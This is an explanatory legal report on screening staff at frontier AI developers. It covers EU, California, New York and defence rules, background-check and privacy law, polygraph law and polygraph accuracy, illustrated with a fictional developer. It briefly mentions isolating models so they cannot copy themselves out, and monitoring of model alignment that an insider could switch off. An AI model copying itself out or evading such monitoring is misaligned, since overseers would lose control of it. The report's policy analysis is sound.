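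The standard names no company that has adopted it, and neither does *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that started the taskforce. According to that page, the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The clearest sign of practical work is in *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile reports that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

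No company could fully comply with version 0.1, because it covers only part of what SL5 will require. A developer could already use the tiers, the interviews and the two-person rules, and might do so without announcing it. But similar measures at a company don't prove that it has adopted the standard. OpenAI, for example, was already limiting projects to approved staff by July 2025, eight months before the Task Force published its first version.

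## Does any law or official code already require AI developers to screen staff?

No American law on frontier AI requires developers to screen staff as Section 19 requires banks to check applicants. The clearest official request for background checks is in a European code of practice that companies can choose whether to sign. California and New York require large developers to explain how they protect model weights, but let them choose how to do it. Defence contractors already have to screen people who handle some government information, and Congress has ordered security rules for military AI that could go further.

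### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not mention staff. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is among the most capable.

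The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must specify which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. ASIS, a professional association for security managers, counts four requirements on insiders. The first is to conduct "background checks on employees and contractors" who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased model weights, or who have access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. The other three are to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and to check training data for signs of tampering.

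The background checks cover roughly the same people Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, but the two commitments are compatible.

The Code does not specify which records a company should search, what should disqualify someone or when to repeat the check. A developer could probably comply by running the ordinary checks described in Anthropic's privacy policy on everyone with access to weights, but a planted applicant with a clean record would pass them.

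Signatories may also replace a measure on the list with another that achieves the same objective, though it is hard to think of a good substitute for vetting staff. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits the checks, because it lets a private employer process criminal-record data only where EU or national law authorises it. A developer might therefore check staff in Paris less thoroughly than staff in San Francisco.

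By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing committed OpenAI and Google to staff checks in more specific terms than anything in their public statements described earlier. It doesn't show whether the two companies carry out the checks or how many people fail them.

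Signatories report their security measures to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these fines are for breaking the Act rather than the Code, the Commission could fine a company for a missed background check only if it concluded that the company's protection as a whole was inadequate.

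### California's duty to publish a plan

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

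"Internal parties" plainly include employees. "Unreleased" is less clear, because SB 53 does not define it. The law uses "deploy" for making a model available to others, so "unreleased weights" most naturally means weights the company has not published, even if customers already use the model.

The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from the previous section, is one of them. A framework that relies on access limits and logs and never mentions vetting would probably satisfy the law. If Larkfield's framework said that it checks the criminal record of every weight custodian, it would have to do so or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General could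 sue. If Larkfield later removed that commitment, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 can make a voluntary promise about screening enforceable, but this also gives companies a reason to promise little. Larkfield takes on more legal risk if it describes its vetting precisely than if it writes that it takes "appropriate measures". It may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets, as long as it explains the redaction as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years. For any company large enough to be covered, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

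Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This could cover screening indirectly, since NIST's catalogue of security controls includes it. But a company can describe its approach to a standard without adopting every control in it.

SB 53's ban on false statements may matter more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break the law by claiming to vet everyone with access to weights when it didn't, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had only called weak checks "strict".

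The state might not hear about an insider who succeeded. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a Larkfield engineer sold the weights to a foreign intelligence service and nobody got hurt, the theft alone would not require a report. An employee might still report the company's failings, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, which includes ignoring its own framework. Some of the insider-risk investigators that AI companies are now hiring would probably qualify for this protection.

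### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to their models. "Administrative" protections could easily include staff screening, but the bill did not mention it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended Act follows SB 53 closely. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights but leaves the method to them. It goes further than SB 53 on oversight by creating an office for AI developers within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.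 These duties begin on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to comply with them.

### The defence act's AI security framework

Section 1513 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover risks "posed to and by the workforce," including insider threats, but this refers to the department's own workforce, so it does not require an AI company to screen its engineers.

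Other parts of Section 1513 do apply to companies. The Secretary must require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department to follow the framework's best practices. The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government's most sensitive computer systems. Since the government vets many of the people who work on those systems, the department could reasonably decide that comparable protection includes vetting. But Congress left that decision to the department. It required a progress report within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework.

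Section 1513 could also affect more of a developer's business than the clearance system does. It covers the weights and code of an AI system that the Defense Department acquires, and the methods used to develop it, even if none of this is classified. If the department buys a model that the company also sells to everyone else, rules for protecting the military's copy would be hard to limit to a few engineers. But the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and must tailor the rules narrowly where practicable.

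The department will probably enforce the framework through its contracts. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, explains that Congress directed the department to add the framework to defence procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security.

At its second level, CMMC already requires contractors to "screen individuals prior to authorizing access to organizational systems containing CUI". CUI, or controlled unclassified information, is material that the government wants protected but has not classified, such as some technical drawings. Depending on the contract, either the company or an outside assessor checks compliance. A company that fails can lose its eligibility for contracts, and one that lies about its compliance risks a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

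Like the EU Code, this rule requires a check but doesn't specify how thorough it must be. It protects the government's information rather than the company's. An AI developer that handles military technical data must screen staff who can access the systems holding it, but model weights it trained for commercial customers would not normally count as CUI.

According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Section 6601 of the same act also requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Companies can use such guidance to improve their vetting, but they do not break the law by ignoring it.

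Two proposals from June 2026 address staff more directly. Representative Jackson of Texas offered an amendment to a defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), under which the Pentagon would issue guidance to its AI contractors on "personnel vetting", access controls and monitoring. The guidance would identify the jobs that need extra security, much as the SL5 Task Force's tiers do, but the amendment expressly makes all of it voluntary. Senator Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, lists attempts by foreign adversaries to use "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations" among security incidents at military AI suppliers, but this definition does not itself require suppliers to vet their staff.

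### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This export rule restricted sales of advanced chips abroad and, for the first time, exports of the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Companies could apply for a status that let them supply large foreign data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet security conditions that covered personnel as well as networks and buildings.

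These conditions applied only to companies that wanted easier exports, so a developer that kept its chips and weights in the United States would not have had to meet them. For companies that wanted to build abroad, however, easier exports could have been an effective incentive to comply. A company that failed to meet the conditions risked losing its status, a much bigger commercial loss than a $1 million fine.

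No company ever had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that faced tighter limits on chips, not to the personnel conditions in particular.

### The White House Accord

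On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

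webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls that the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this. The first layer covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into computer systems. None of the four mentions vetting employees or preventing them from stealing model weights.

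In December, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

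An auditor checking whether the controls work might still ask who can switch off the monitoring of a model and how the company chose those people, because an engineer with that power can defeat the first layer. Each company could also put screening into its own minimum standards. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but a law that copied the accord as written would not require companies to screen staff.

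| Instrument | Is staff screening required? | Who must comply | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for people with access to unreleased weights, unless an alternative achieves the same objective | Companies that sign | The EU's AI Office | Closer scrutiny; fines if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Only implied, unless the company promises it | Large frontier developers | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
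| RAISE Act | Only implied | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | A new state office and New York's Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Section 1513 | Possible under future rules | AI suppliers to the Pentagon | The Pentagon | Depends on future contract terms |
| CMMC, second level | Yes, for access to systems holding CUI | Defence contractors with CUI | The company or an outside assessor | Loss of contracts; possible fraud claims |
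| January 2025 export rule | Personnel security was a condition of special export status | Companies seeking that status | The Commerce Department | Loss of the status; never applied |
| White House Accord | Not mentioned | Six signatories | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |

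## How deeply may a private employer investigate its applicants and staff?

An AI developer that chooses to vet its staff must follow employment and privacy laws written for ordinary jobs. These laws allow deeper checks than any AI company has publicly described, but they usually forbid an employer to buy a background report in secret, and they forbid some questions. California's laws matter most because most frontier developers are based there.

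### Background reports in California

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), passed in 1975, regulates background reports that employers buy. Its definition, reprinted by FindLaw, covers information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", obtained "through any means". The supplier must collect such information for a fee to pass it to others. The Act covers both an ordinary criminal-record search and a former intelligence officer's report on an applicant's foreign contacts. It also applies when an employer is deciding whether to promote, reassign or keep an employee.

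Under section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code, the employer must first give the person a written notice in a document that contains nothing else. The notice gives the purpose of the report, the nature and scope of the investigation, and the name and contact details of the firm doing it, and explains the person's right to inspect the firm's file. The employer then needs the person's written consent. It must also offer a box to tick for a copy of the report and, if the person ticks it, send the copy within three business days of receiving the report.

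Employers must comply with both ICRAA and California's law on credit reports when a report covers both credit and character. The California Supreme Court held this in *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018), finding that employers can comply with both laws. It rejected a state appeal court's 2007 view, from two tenant-screening cases, that ICRAA was unconstitutionally vague where the laws overlapped. Eileen Connor, a school bus driver and one of 1,200 plaintiffs with identical claims, said her employer had ordered checks on her without a proper notice or her written consent. Under the ruling, a single report on an engineer's debts and foreign ties could fall under both laws.

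An employer that breaks ICRAA owes the person their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is more, plus legal costs, but the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. In *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that a person can claim the minimum without having suffered any harm. Wal-Mart had hired Tina Parsonage after her check, but its 14-page disclosure listed six reporting firms instead of naming the one it used. Her lawyer had filed similar claims for 141 people, who would receive $1.41 million in total if they all won the minimum. *No Actual Harm Required* (Maatman, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a ruling two weeks before *Parsonage* that reached the same conclusion for more than 100 tenants. The California Supreme Court declined to review Parsonage's case in April, according to its *Results from the petition conference 4/29/26*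 (2026).

### A check for an undisclosed talent programme

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, wants to hire a researcher and pays an outside firm to find out whether she belongs to a foreign talent programme that she has not mentioned. Governments use these programmes to recruit researchers who work abroad. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that China's programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with housing and laboratory space. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage.

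On Monday, Larkfield gives the researcher the notice, which must name the firm and describe the investigation, for example as a review of her outside jobs, research funding and foreign affiliations. ICRAA does not specify how detailed the description must be, so Larkfield probably does not have to name the programme it is concerned about or the websites the firm will search. She signs the consent form and ticks the box for a copy. Larkfield certifies to the firm that it has given her the notice, and the firm starts work. If the firm will also look for convictions, California's Fair Chance Act requires Larkfield to make her a conditional offer first.

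The firm compares her CV with foreign university websites, grant announcements and patents, and calls former colleagues. On Thursday of the next week, it reports that a Chinese university lists someone with her name as a visiting professor under a state programme. Larkfield must send her a copy of the report by the following Tuesday.

If Larkfield wants to reject her because of the report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to give her a copy of the report and a description of her rights before it makes the rejection final, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Larkfield must do this even if she never ticked the box. Under section 1786.40 of the Civil Code, it must also tell her that it obtained a report and who prepared it.

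These steps protect honest applicants from mistakes. The visiting professor might be a different person with the same name, since thousands of people can share a Chinese name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. Parsonage's report wrongly linked her to an offence involving a commercial vehicle.

### Searches by the company's own staff

Larkfield could avoid most of these duties by using its own investigators. Under section 1786.55 of the Civil Code, ICRAA doesn't cover background investigations that an employer does without a reporting agency. Larkfield's staff could read the same websites and call the same colleagues without having to give notice, get a consent form or provide a copy of the report.

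Section 1786.53 of the Civil Code makes an exception for public records, which it defines as records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and unpaid judgments. If Larkfield finds such a record, it must send the researcher a copy within seven days unless she has waived that right. If it rejects her because of the record, it must send her a copy even if she has waived the right. A foreign university's staff page is not a public record under this definition, so if Larkfield rejects her because of one, she might never learn why.

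It is less clear how much outside help Larkfield can use. A subscription to a patent database seems safe, but a vendor that compiles a profile of a named applicant for a fee looks like a reporting agency, even if Larkfield's staff write the final assessment. Section 1786.55 preserves lawyers' confidentiality but does not obviously exempt an investigator whom Larkfield's lawyers hire.

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to in-house vetting too. Since 2023 it has given applicants and employees the right to know what kinds of personal information a company collects and why, and to request access, correction or deletion. Much of Larkfield's file might still be exempt from these rights, because the Act excludes much publicly available information and lets companies withhold some data they generate for security.

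### When the company already suspects someone

ICRAA's notice, consent and copy rules do not apply if the employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing or misconduct. If its logs show an engineer copying restricted files at night, Larkfield can hire an outside firm to investigate him without warning him.

The exception is much less useful for applicants. The employer must suspect the particular person it is investigating, so a general belief that spies apply to AI companies would not be enough. Joining a talent programme is not itself a crime, as Lyons acknowledges, though lying about it on an application could be misconduct. Federal law has a similar exception, but Federal Trade Commission staff read it as covering only current employees, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider* (2015).

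| | Outside firm checks an applicant | Company's own staff check an applicant | Outside firm investigates a suspected employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAA notice and written consent | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Copy of the findings | Within three business days, on request | Only court and similar public records, within seven days unless waived | Not required during the investigation |
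| If the company acts on the findings | A copy first, then the firm's name and address | A copy of any public record it relied on | A summary afterwards, which can leave out many sources |

### Does ICRAA block counterintelligence checks?

Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that ICRAA in effect "prevents companies from conducting" counterintelligence assessments, because candidates should not see them. He asked Congress to override the law. The Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* repeats his point.

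ICRAA does not support so strong a claim. It does not forbid a company to ask about foreign ties, and it lets an outside firm investigate them if the person is notified and consents. It does prevent an employer from keeping the firm's report secret from someone the employer has no particular reason to suspect.

ICRAA also generally bars an outside firm from reporting adverse information more than seven years old (Civil Code section 1786.18), so the firm might have to omit a talent-programme contract that ended in 2017. The section relaxes this limit for employers that a regulator explicitly requires to check older records, but no American regulator requires AI developers to do so. If an acquaintance makes a damaging claim, the firm must also try to confirm it, unless the acquaintance is the best possible source.

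Lyons is right that disclosure carries a risk. A planted applicant who receives the report learns what the firm found, and her sponsor can remove the same clue from the next candidate's history. The firm can reduce this risk by leaving its methods out of the report. Section 1786.10 of the Civil Code also lets it withhold many of its sources, though not public records or databases available for sale. But if the applicant sues, she can seek the other sources through the court, and after *Parsonage* she can sue over a faulty notice alone.

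To let companies keep outside checks secret, as Lyons wants, Congress would have to change the Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override California's ICRAA. The federal act (text on GovInfo) also requires a separate written notice and written consent. Its exemptions for national security investigations apply only to government agencies, and only if the agency's head makes a written finding.

His argument is also weaker for large developers, because they can investigate applicants themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been hiring counterintelligence staff. A start-up with 40 employees probably cannot afford a Chinese-speaking investigator, so it faces a harder choice between an outside check that the applicant can read and a shallow check of its own.

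### What a company can put on a disclosure form

A Californian company would need to edit the "Private SF-86" that Thiergart and colleagues recommend before using it. The government's form includes questions about arrests, but California's Labor Code bars most employers from asking about an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. Since 2024, California has also barred most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use. That rule exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, but a purely commercial job at an AI developer would not qualify.

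Employers cannot demand applicants' personal social media passwords or demand that they open private accounts for inspection. They can read public posts, and they can ask an employee for private material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

California bans employers from using credit reports for most jobs, but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets. Larkfield could therefore buy a credit report on the custodian of its model weights, but probably not on a recruiter who sees no confidential technology.

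The rules on health questions depend on when the employer asks. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer cannot ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer. After a conditional offer, it can require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one. California also requires the examination to be job-related and necessary for the business. Questions to existing staff must meet a similar test.

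A psychological test counts as a medical examination if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a personality test that an employer used to choose people for promotion. Tests of honesty or working habits usually don't count as medical examinations, but a separate federal law covers lie detectors. Employers must keep medical results in separate, confidential files, so a security team cannot simply add them to an insider-threat record.

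### Monitoring and biometric data

California's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the state, but courts weigh an intrusion against the reason for it. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer had hidden a camera in two workers' office to catch someone misusing a computer at night. The California Supreme Court found that this intruded on the workers' privacy, but it did not hold the employer liable, because the surveillance was limited and had a legitimate purpose. A written policy like Anthropic's makes it harder for staff to argue that they expected privacy on company systems. Even with such a policy, recording a confidential phone call in California generally requires everyone's consent.

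Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), from a law firm, notes that regulators also added requirements for automated decisions to California's privacy rules in 2025. From January 2027, an employer that lets software largely replace human judgement in hiring or firing must tell the people affected beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal. A program that only flags unusual downloads for an investigator to assess would probably avoid those duties. In June 2026, California's legislature was considering a bill on automated decisions, SB 947, after Governor Newsom vetoed a similar one in 2025.

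Illinois has the best-known limits on fingerprint and face scans. Before collecting them, a company must explain in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get a written release, under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any other harm. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery instead of one for every scan. The Act lets employers make the release a condition of employment, so a developer could require staff to scan their fingerprints to enter a Chicago laboratory if it gave the notice and got the releases.

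### Politics and life outside work

California's Labor Code bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or threatening their jobs because of those activities, and courts read "political" to include support for a cause. The code also bars employers from rejecting applicants on these grounds. Larkfield could not lawfully refuse to hire an engineer because he had campaigned for a pause in AI development, even if its security team thought people with such views were more likely to leak. If it hired him, it could still dismiss him for copying restricted files, whatever his reasons.

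Other lawful conduct outside work has weaker protection. California lets employees claim lost wages if an employer punishes them for it, but courts have held that this provision mainly enforces rights that already exist in other law. New York protects off-duty recreation and some political activity, unless the activity creates a material conflict of interest involving the employer's trade secrets. A developer could therefore probably object to an engineer's weekend project with a rival laboratory, but not to her volunteering for a candidate.

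California law would also limit the SL5 standard's restrictions on weight custodians after they leave, because the state voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A former custodian must still keep Larkfield's secrets, but she could join a rival immediately.

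## Can an AI company use a lie detector?

Under federal law, a private AI company in the United States cannot use a lie detector to screen applicants or to check its staff from time to time, though it may sometimes ask an employee to take a polygraph test while it investigates a particular theft. This law is much closer to a ban than the laws on background reports and monitoring, which mostly regulate how an employer investigates someone.

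### What federal law forbids

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (EPPA) makes it unlawful for private U.S. employers to "require, request, suggest, or cause" an employee or applicant to take a lie-detector test. It also bars them from punishing someone for refusing or failing a test, and from asking about the results of a test that somebody else gave. An AI company recruiting a former CIA officer, for example, cannot ask whether she passed her last polygraph.

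Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $10,000, and the Labor Department's adjustments for inflation had raised it to $26,262 by 2025. That sum would be minor for a frontier developer. Lawsuits are a bigger risk, since an employee or applicant has three years to sue for a job, a promotion or lost wages, and the court can also award legal costs. People can waive these rights only when they settle a case, so Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, could not put consent to polygraphs in its employment contracts.

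### Polygraphs, voice analysers and AI tools

EPPA's definition of "lie detector" covers polygraphs, voice-stress analysers and any "similar device" used to judge whether a person is being honest. A polygraph continuously records changes in the person's circulation, breathing and sweating, which an examiner then interprets. The exemptions for private employers allow only polygraphs, so a company may not use a voice-stress analyser even on someone it strongly suspects of theft.

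The definition is older than modern AI but clearly covers some AI tools. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any system that analyses voice stress is a lie detector, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty. Software that judges honesty from facial expressions is probably a "similar device".

It is less clear whether software that analyzes text counts as a lie detector. The regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests from the definition, even if a machine scores them, so a company might argue that using a language model to look for deceptive wording in interview transcripts is such a test. But a court could just as reasonably call the model an electrical device for diagnosing dishonesty. Software that compares an employee's account with door and file logs is legally safer, because it checks facts without judging how the person spoke.

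The government has been cautious about these tools too. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had been preparing AI that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. At the end of September 2026, DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, told Sternstein that its polygraph research did not involve generative AI, language models, or facial or vocal analysis. The agency did not address other models described in Pentagon slides, which search speech and writing for signs of deception. Critics told Sternstein that such methods lack scientific backing.

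### Exemptions that mostly do not fit an AI developer

EPPA does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers. A separate exemption lets federal agencies test certain contractors' staff for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes. It covers contractors to the NSA and the CIA, people whose contract work involves Top Secret information, and FBI contractors' employees who work on the FBI contract.

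For the Defense Department, the exemption covers "any employee of any contractor", whether or not the employee works on the contract or has a clearance. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, so on a literal reading EPPA would not stop the government from testing an OpenAI engineer who worked only on ChatGPT. But the exemption only lifts a prohibition, so the Pentagon would still need separate authority for the test and would have to follow its own rules. The company could not run the test itself, because the Labor Department's regulations (*Exemptions*, Code of Federal Regulations) reserve this exemption for the federal government.

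Another exemption lets security firms give polygraph tests to applicants who would protect certain assets, including trade secrets and research data. At least half of the firm's revenue must come from providing guards, alarm systems or armoured cars, so Larkfield would not qualify by employing its own guards, but a guard company it hires might. The regulations give the example of a guard who protects a restricted office used only for developing and storing secret research data. The guard company can test an applicant for that post, but not one who would guard the building's front entrance. It must tell applicants in writing that the test is not a condition of employment, and it may not reject them solely because they refuse or fail. Federal law would therefore let the guard company ask an applicant who would guard Larkfield's weight room to take a polygraph, but would not let Larkfield ask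 an engineer who can copy the weights to take one.

The remaining industry exemption covers only staff with access to controlled drugs at companies registered to make, distribute or dispense them, so an AI company cannot use it to protect a model.

### How the investigation exemption would apply to stolen weights

Suppose an AI company discovers that someone copied model weights from restricted storage, which twelve employees can access. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA) allows an employer to request a polygraph during an ongoing investigation of an economic loss, but only under several conditions.

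Larkfield must be investigating a specific incident before it can test its staff. The copying of the weights qualifies, because the regulations count the misappropriation of trade secrets as a direct loss, and Larkfield would not have to wait until a rival used them. If its only evidence were a rival's suspiciously similar model, Larkfield could not test its researchers to find out whether one of them had leaked something. The regulations rule out such a "fishing expedition", as they do for a warehouse that keeps losing stock and doesn't know how.

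The employee must have had access to the stolen property, and Larkfield must reasonably suspect that particular person. All twelve had access, but access alone is not grounds for suspicion, so Larkfield cannot test them all on that basis. Suppose door records show that one weight custodian entered the building at 1:40 that morning, although she told investigators she was at home. An inconsistency like that can be enough to justify suspicion. If she had been the only person with access, that might also be enough, provided Larkfield had ruled out other explanations, such as a hacker using her login.

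Larkfield must then give her a signed statement that identifies the loss, describes her access and explains in detail why it suspects her. The statement can omit the name of a colleague who reported her. She must receive it at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, so if she gets it at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the test cannot begin before 4 p.m. on Tuesday. A guilty employee could use those four days to warn an accomplice or destroy evidence, so Larkfield would be wise to suspend her access and preserve its records before giving her the statement.

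*Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions for the test itself. The custodian can consult a lawyer before each phase and read every question in advance. She can stop at any time, but otherwise the session must last at least 90 minutes. The examiner's relevant questions must concern the investigation, so he could ask whether she copied the weights but not question her generally about relatives abroad. He may not ask about her political beliefs, so if Larkfield thinks she leaked the model because she opposes the company's plans for AI, it would have to look for evidence of that motive elsewhere.

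If she fails, Larkfield must interview her again and give her the questions, the charts and the examiner's conclusions before taking action against her. It cannot dismiss her over the result, or over a refusal to take the test, without additional evidence. But evidence of her access, together with the grounds for suspicion, can count, so a company that had good enough reasons to request the test may already have enough to dismiss her.

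Larkfield may tell the authorities if the employee admits to a crime during the test, but it needs a court order to give them the rest of the results. This gives an innocent employee who fails some protection against her employer sending the results to the FBI.

If the weights were in a cloud company's data centre, that company could investigate its own staff under the same exemption. The regulations treat the theft of a client's property as a loss to a business that has custody of it or is responsible for its security.

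### Stricter state laws

EPPA leaves stricter state laws in force for private employers. California's Labor Code section 432.2 forbids employers to require a polygraph or similar test as a condition of getting or keeping a job. An employer may request one only after telling the person in writing that it cannot be required. Under federal law, Larkfield could treat the custodian's refusal as one reason among others for dismissing her. In California, dismissing her partly for refusing would probably amount to making the test a condition of employment, so Larkfield should rely on the other evidence. The section exempts governments but not security firms, so Larkfield's guard company would have to follow the same rules when it hires.

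California's Penal Code also requires a person's written consent before anyone uses a system that analyses their voice to judge whether they are telling the truth. That consent does not exempt an employer from EPPA, which bars employers from requesting a voice-stress test.

Massachusetts forbids employers from even requesting a lie-detector test, with no exception for a company investigating a theft. In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), a federal judge refused to dismiss a job applicant's lawsuit under that law. The applicant claimed that the company's video interview used AI to assess his integrity, partly from his facial expressions. The judge did not decide whether the software was a lie detector, but employers now have reason to worry about buying such tools.

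Washington State's lie detector ban exempts people in sensitive positions directly involving national security. This exemption would not help an AI company there, because the federal ban still applies.

### How accurate are polygraphs?

The most thorough assessment is still *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The Department of Energy commissioned it when it was testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The Council analysed 52 laboratory datasets. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Half of the datasets scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

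These results are well above chance, but most came from experiments in which volunteers lied about a specific event, such as a mock theft, and had no training in beating the test. A spy has much more at stake than a volunteer, and a foreign intelligence service can train him.

Screening is also harder because the examiner has no known event to ask about. The National Research Council gives the example of asking whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may not know which past conversations count, and may react as if she were lying. An AI researcher would have the same difficulty if asked whether she had ever shared confidential ideas, particularly if she often talks to people at conferences. In a 2002 news release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*, the National Academies advised the government not to rely on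 polygraphs to find spies among applicants or staff.

Later research has not settled the dispute. A 2011 survey of studies by the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, put accuracy at 89% for tests about a single event and 85% for tests that cover several separate issues, as screening usually does. Those figures leave out inconclusive results. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two psychologists who have long criticised the test, reviewed newer studies in 2019 and concluded that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the Council's doubts still held. Both sides have a stake in the answer, but the case against mass screening does not depend on which of them is right.

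### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated the problem with an imaginary group of 10,000 people that includes ten spies, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, close to the top of the laboratory range. An examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. A low threshold catches most spies but also fails many innocent people, while a high one fails few innocent people but misses most spies.

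| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

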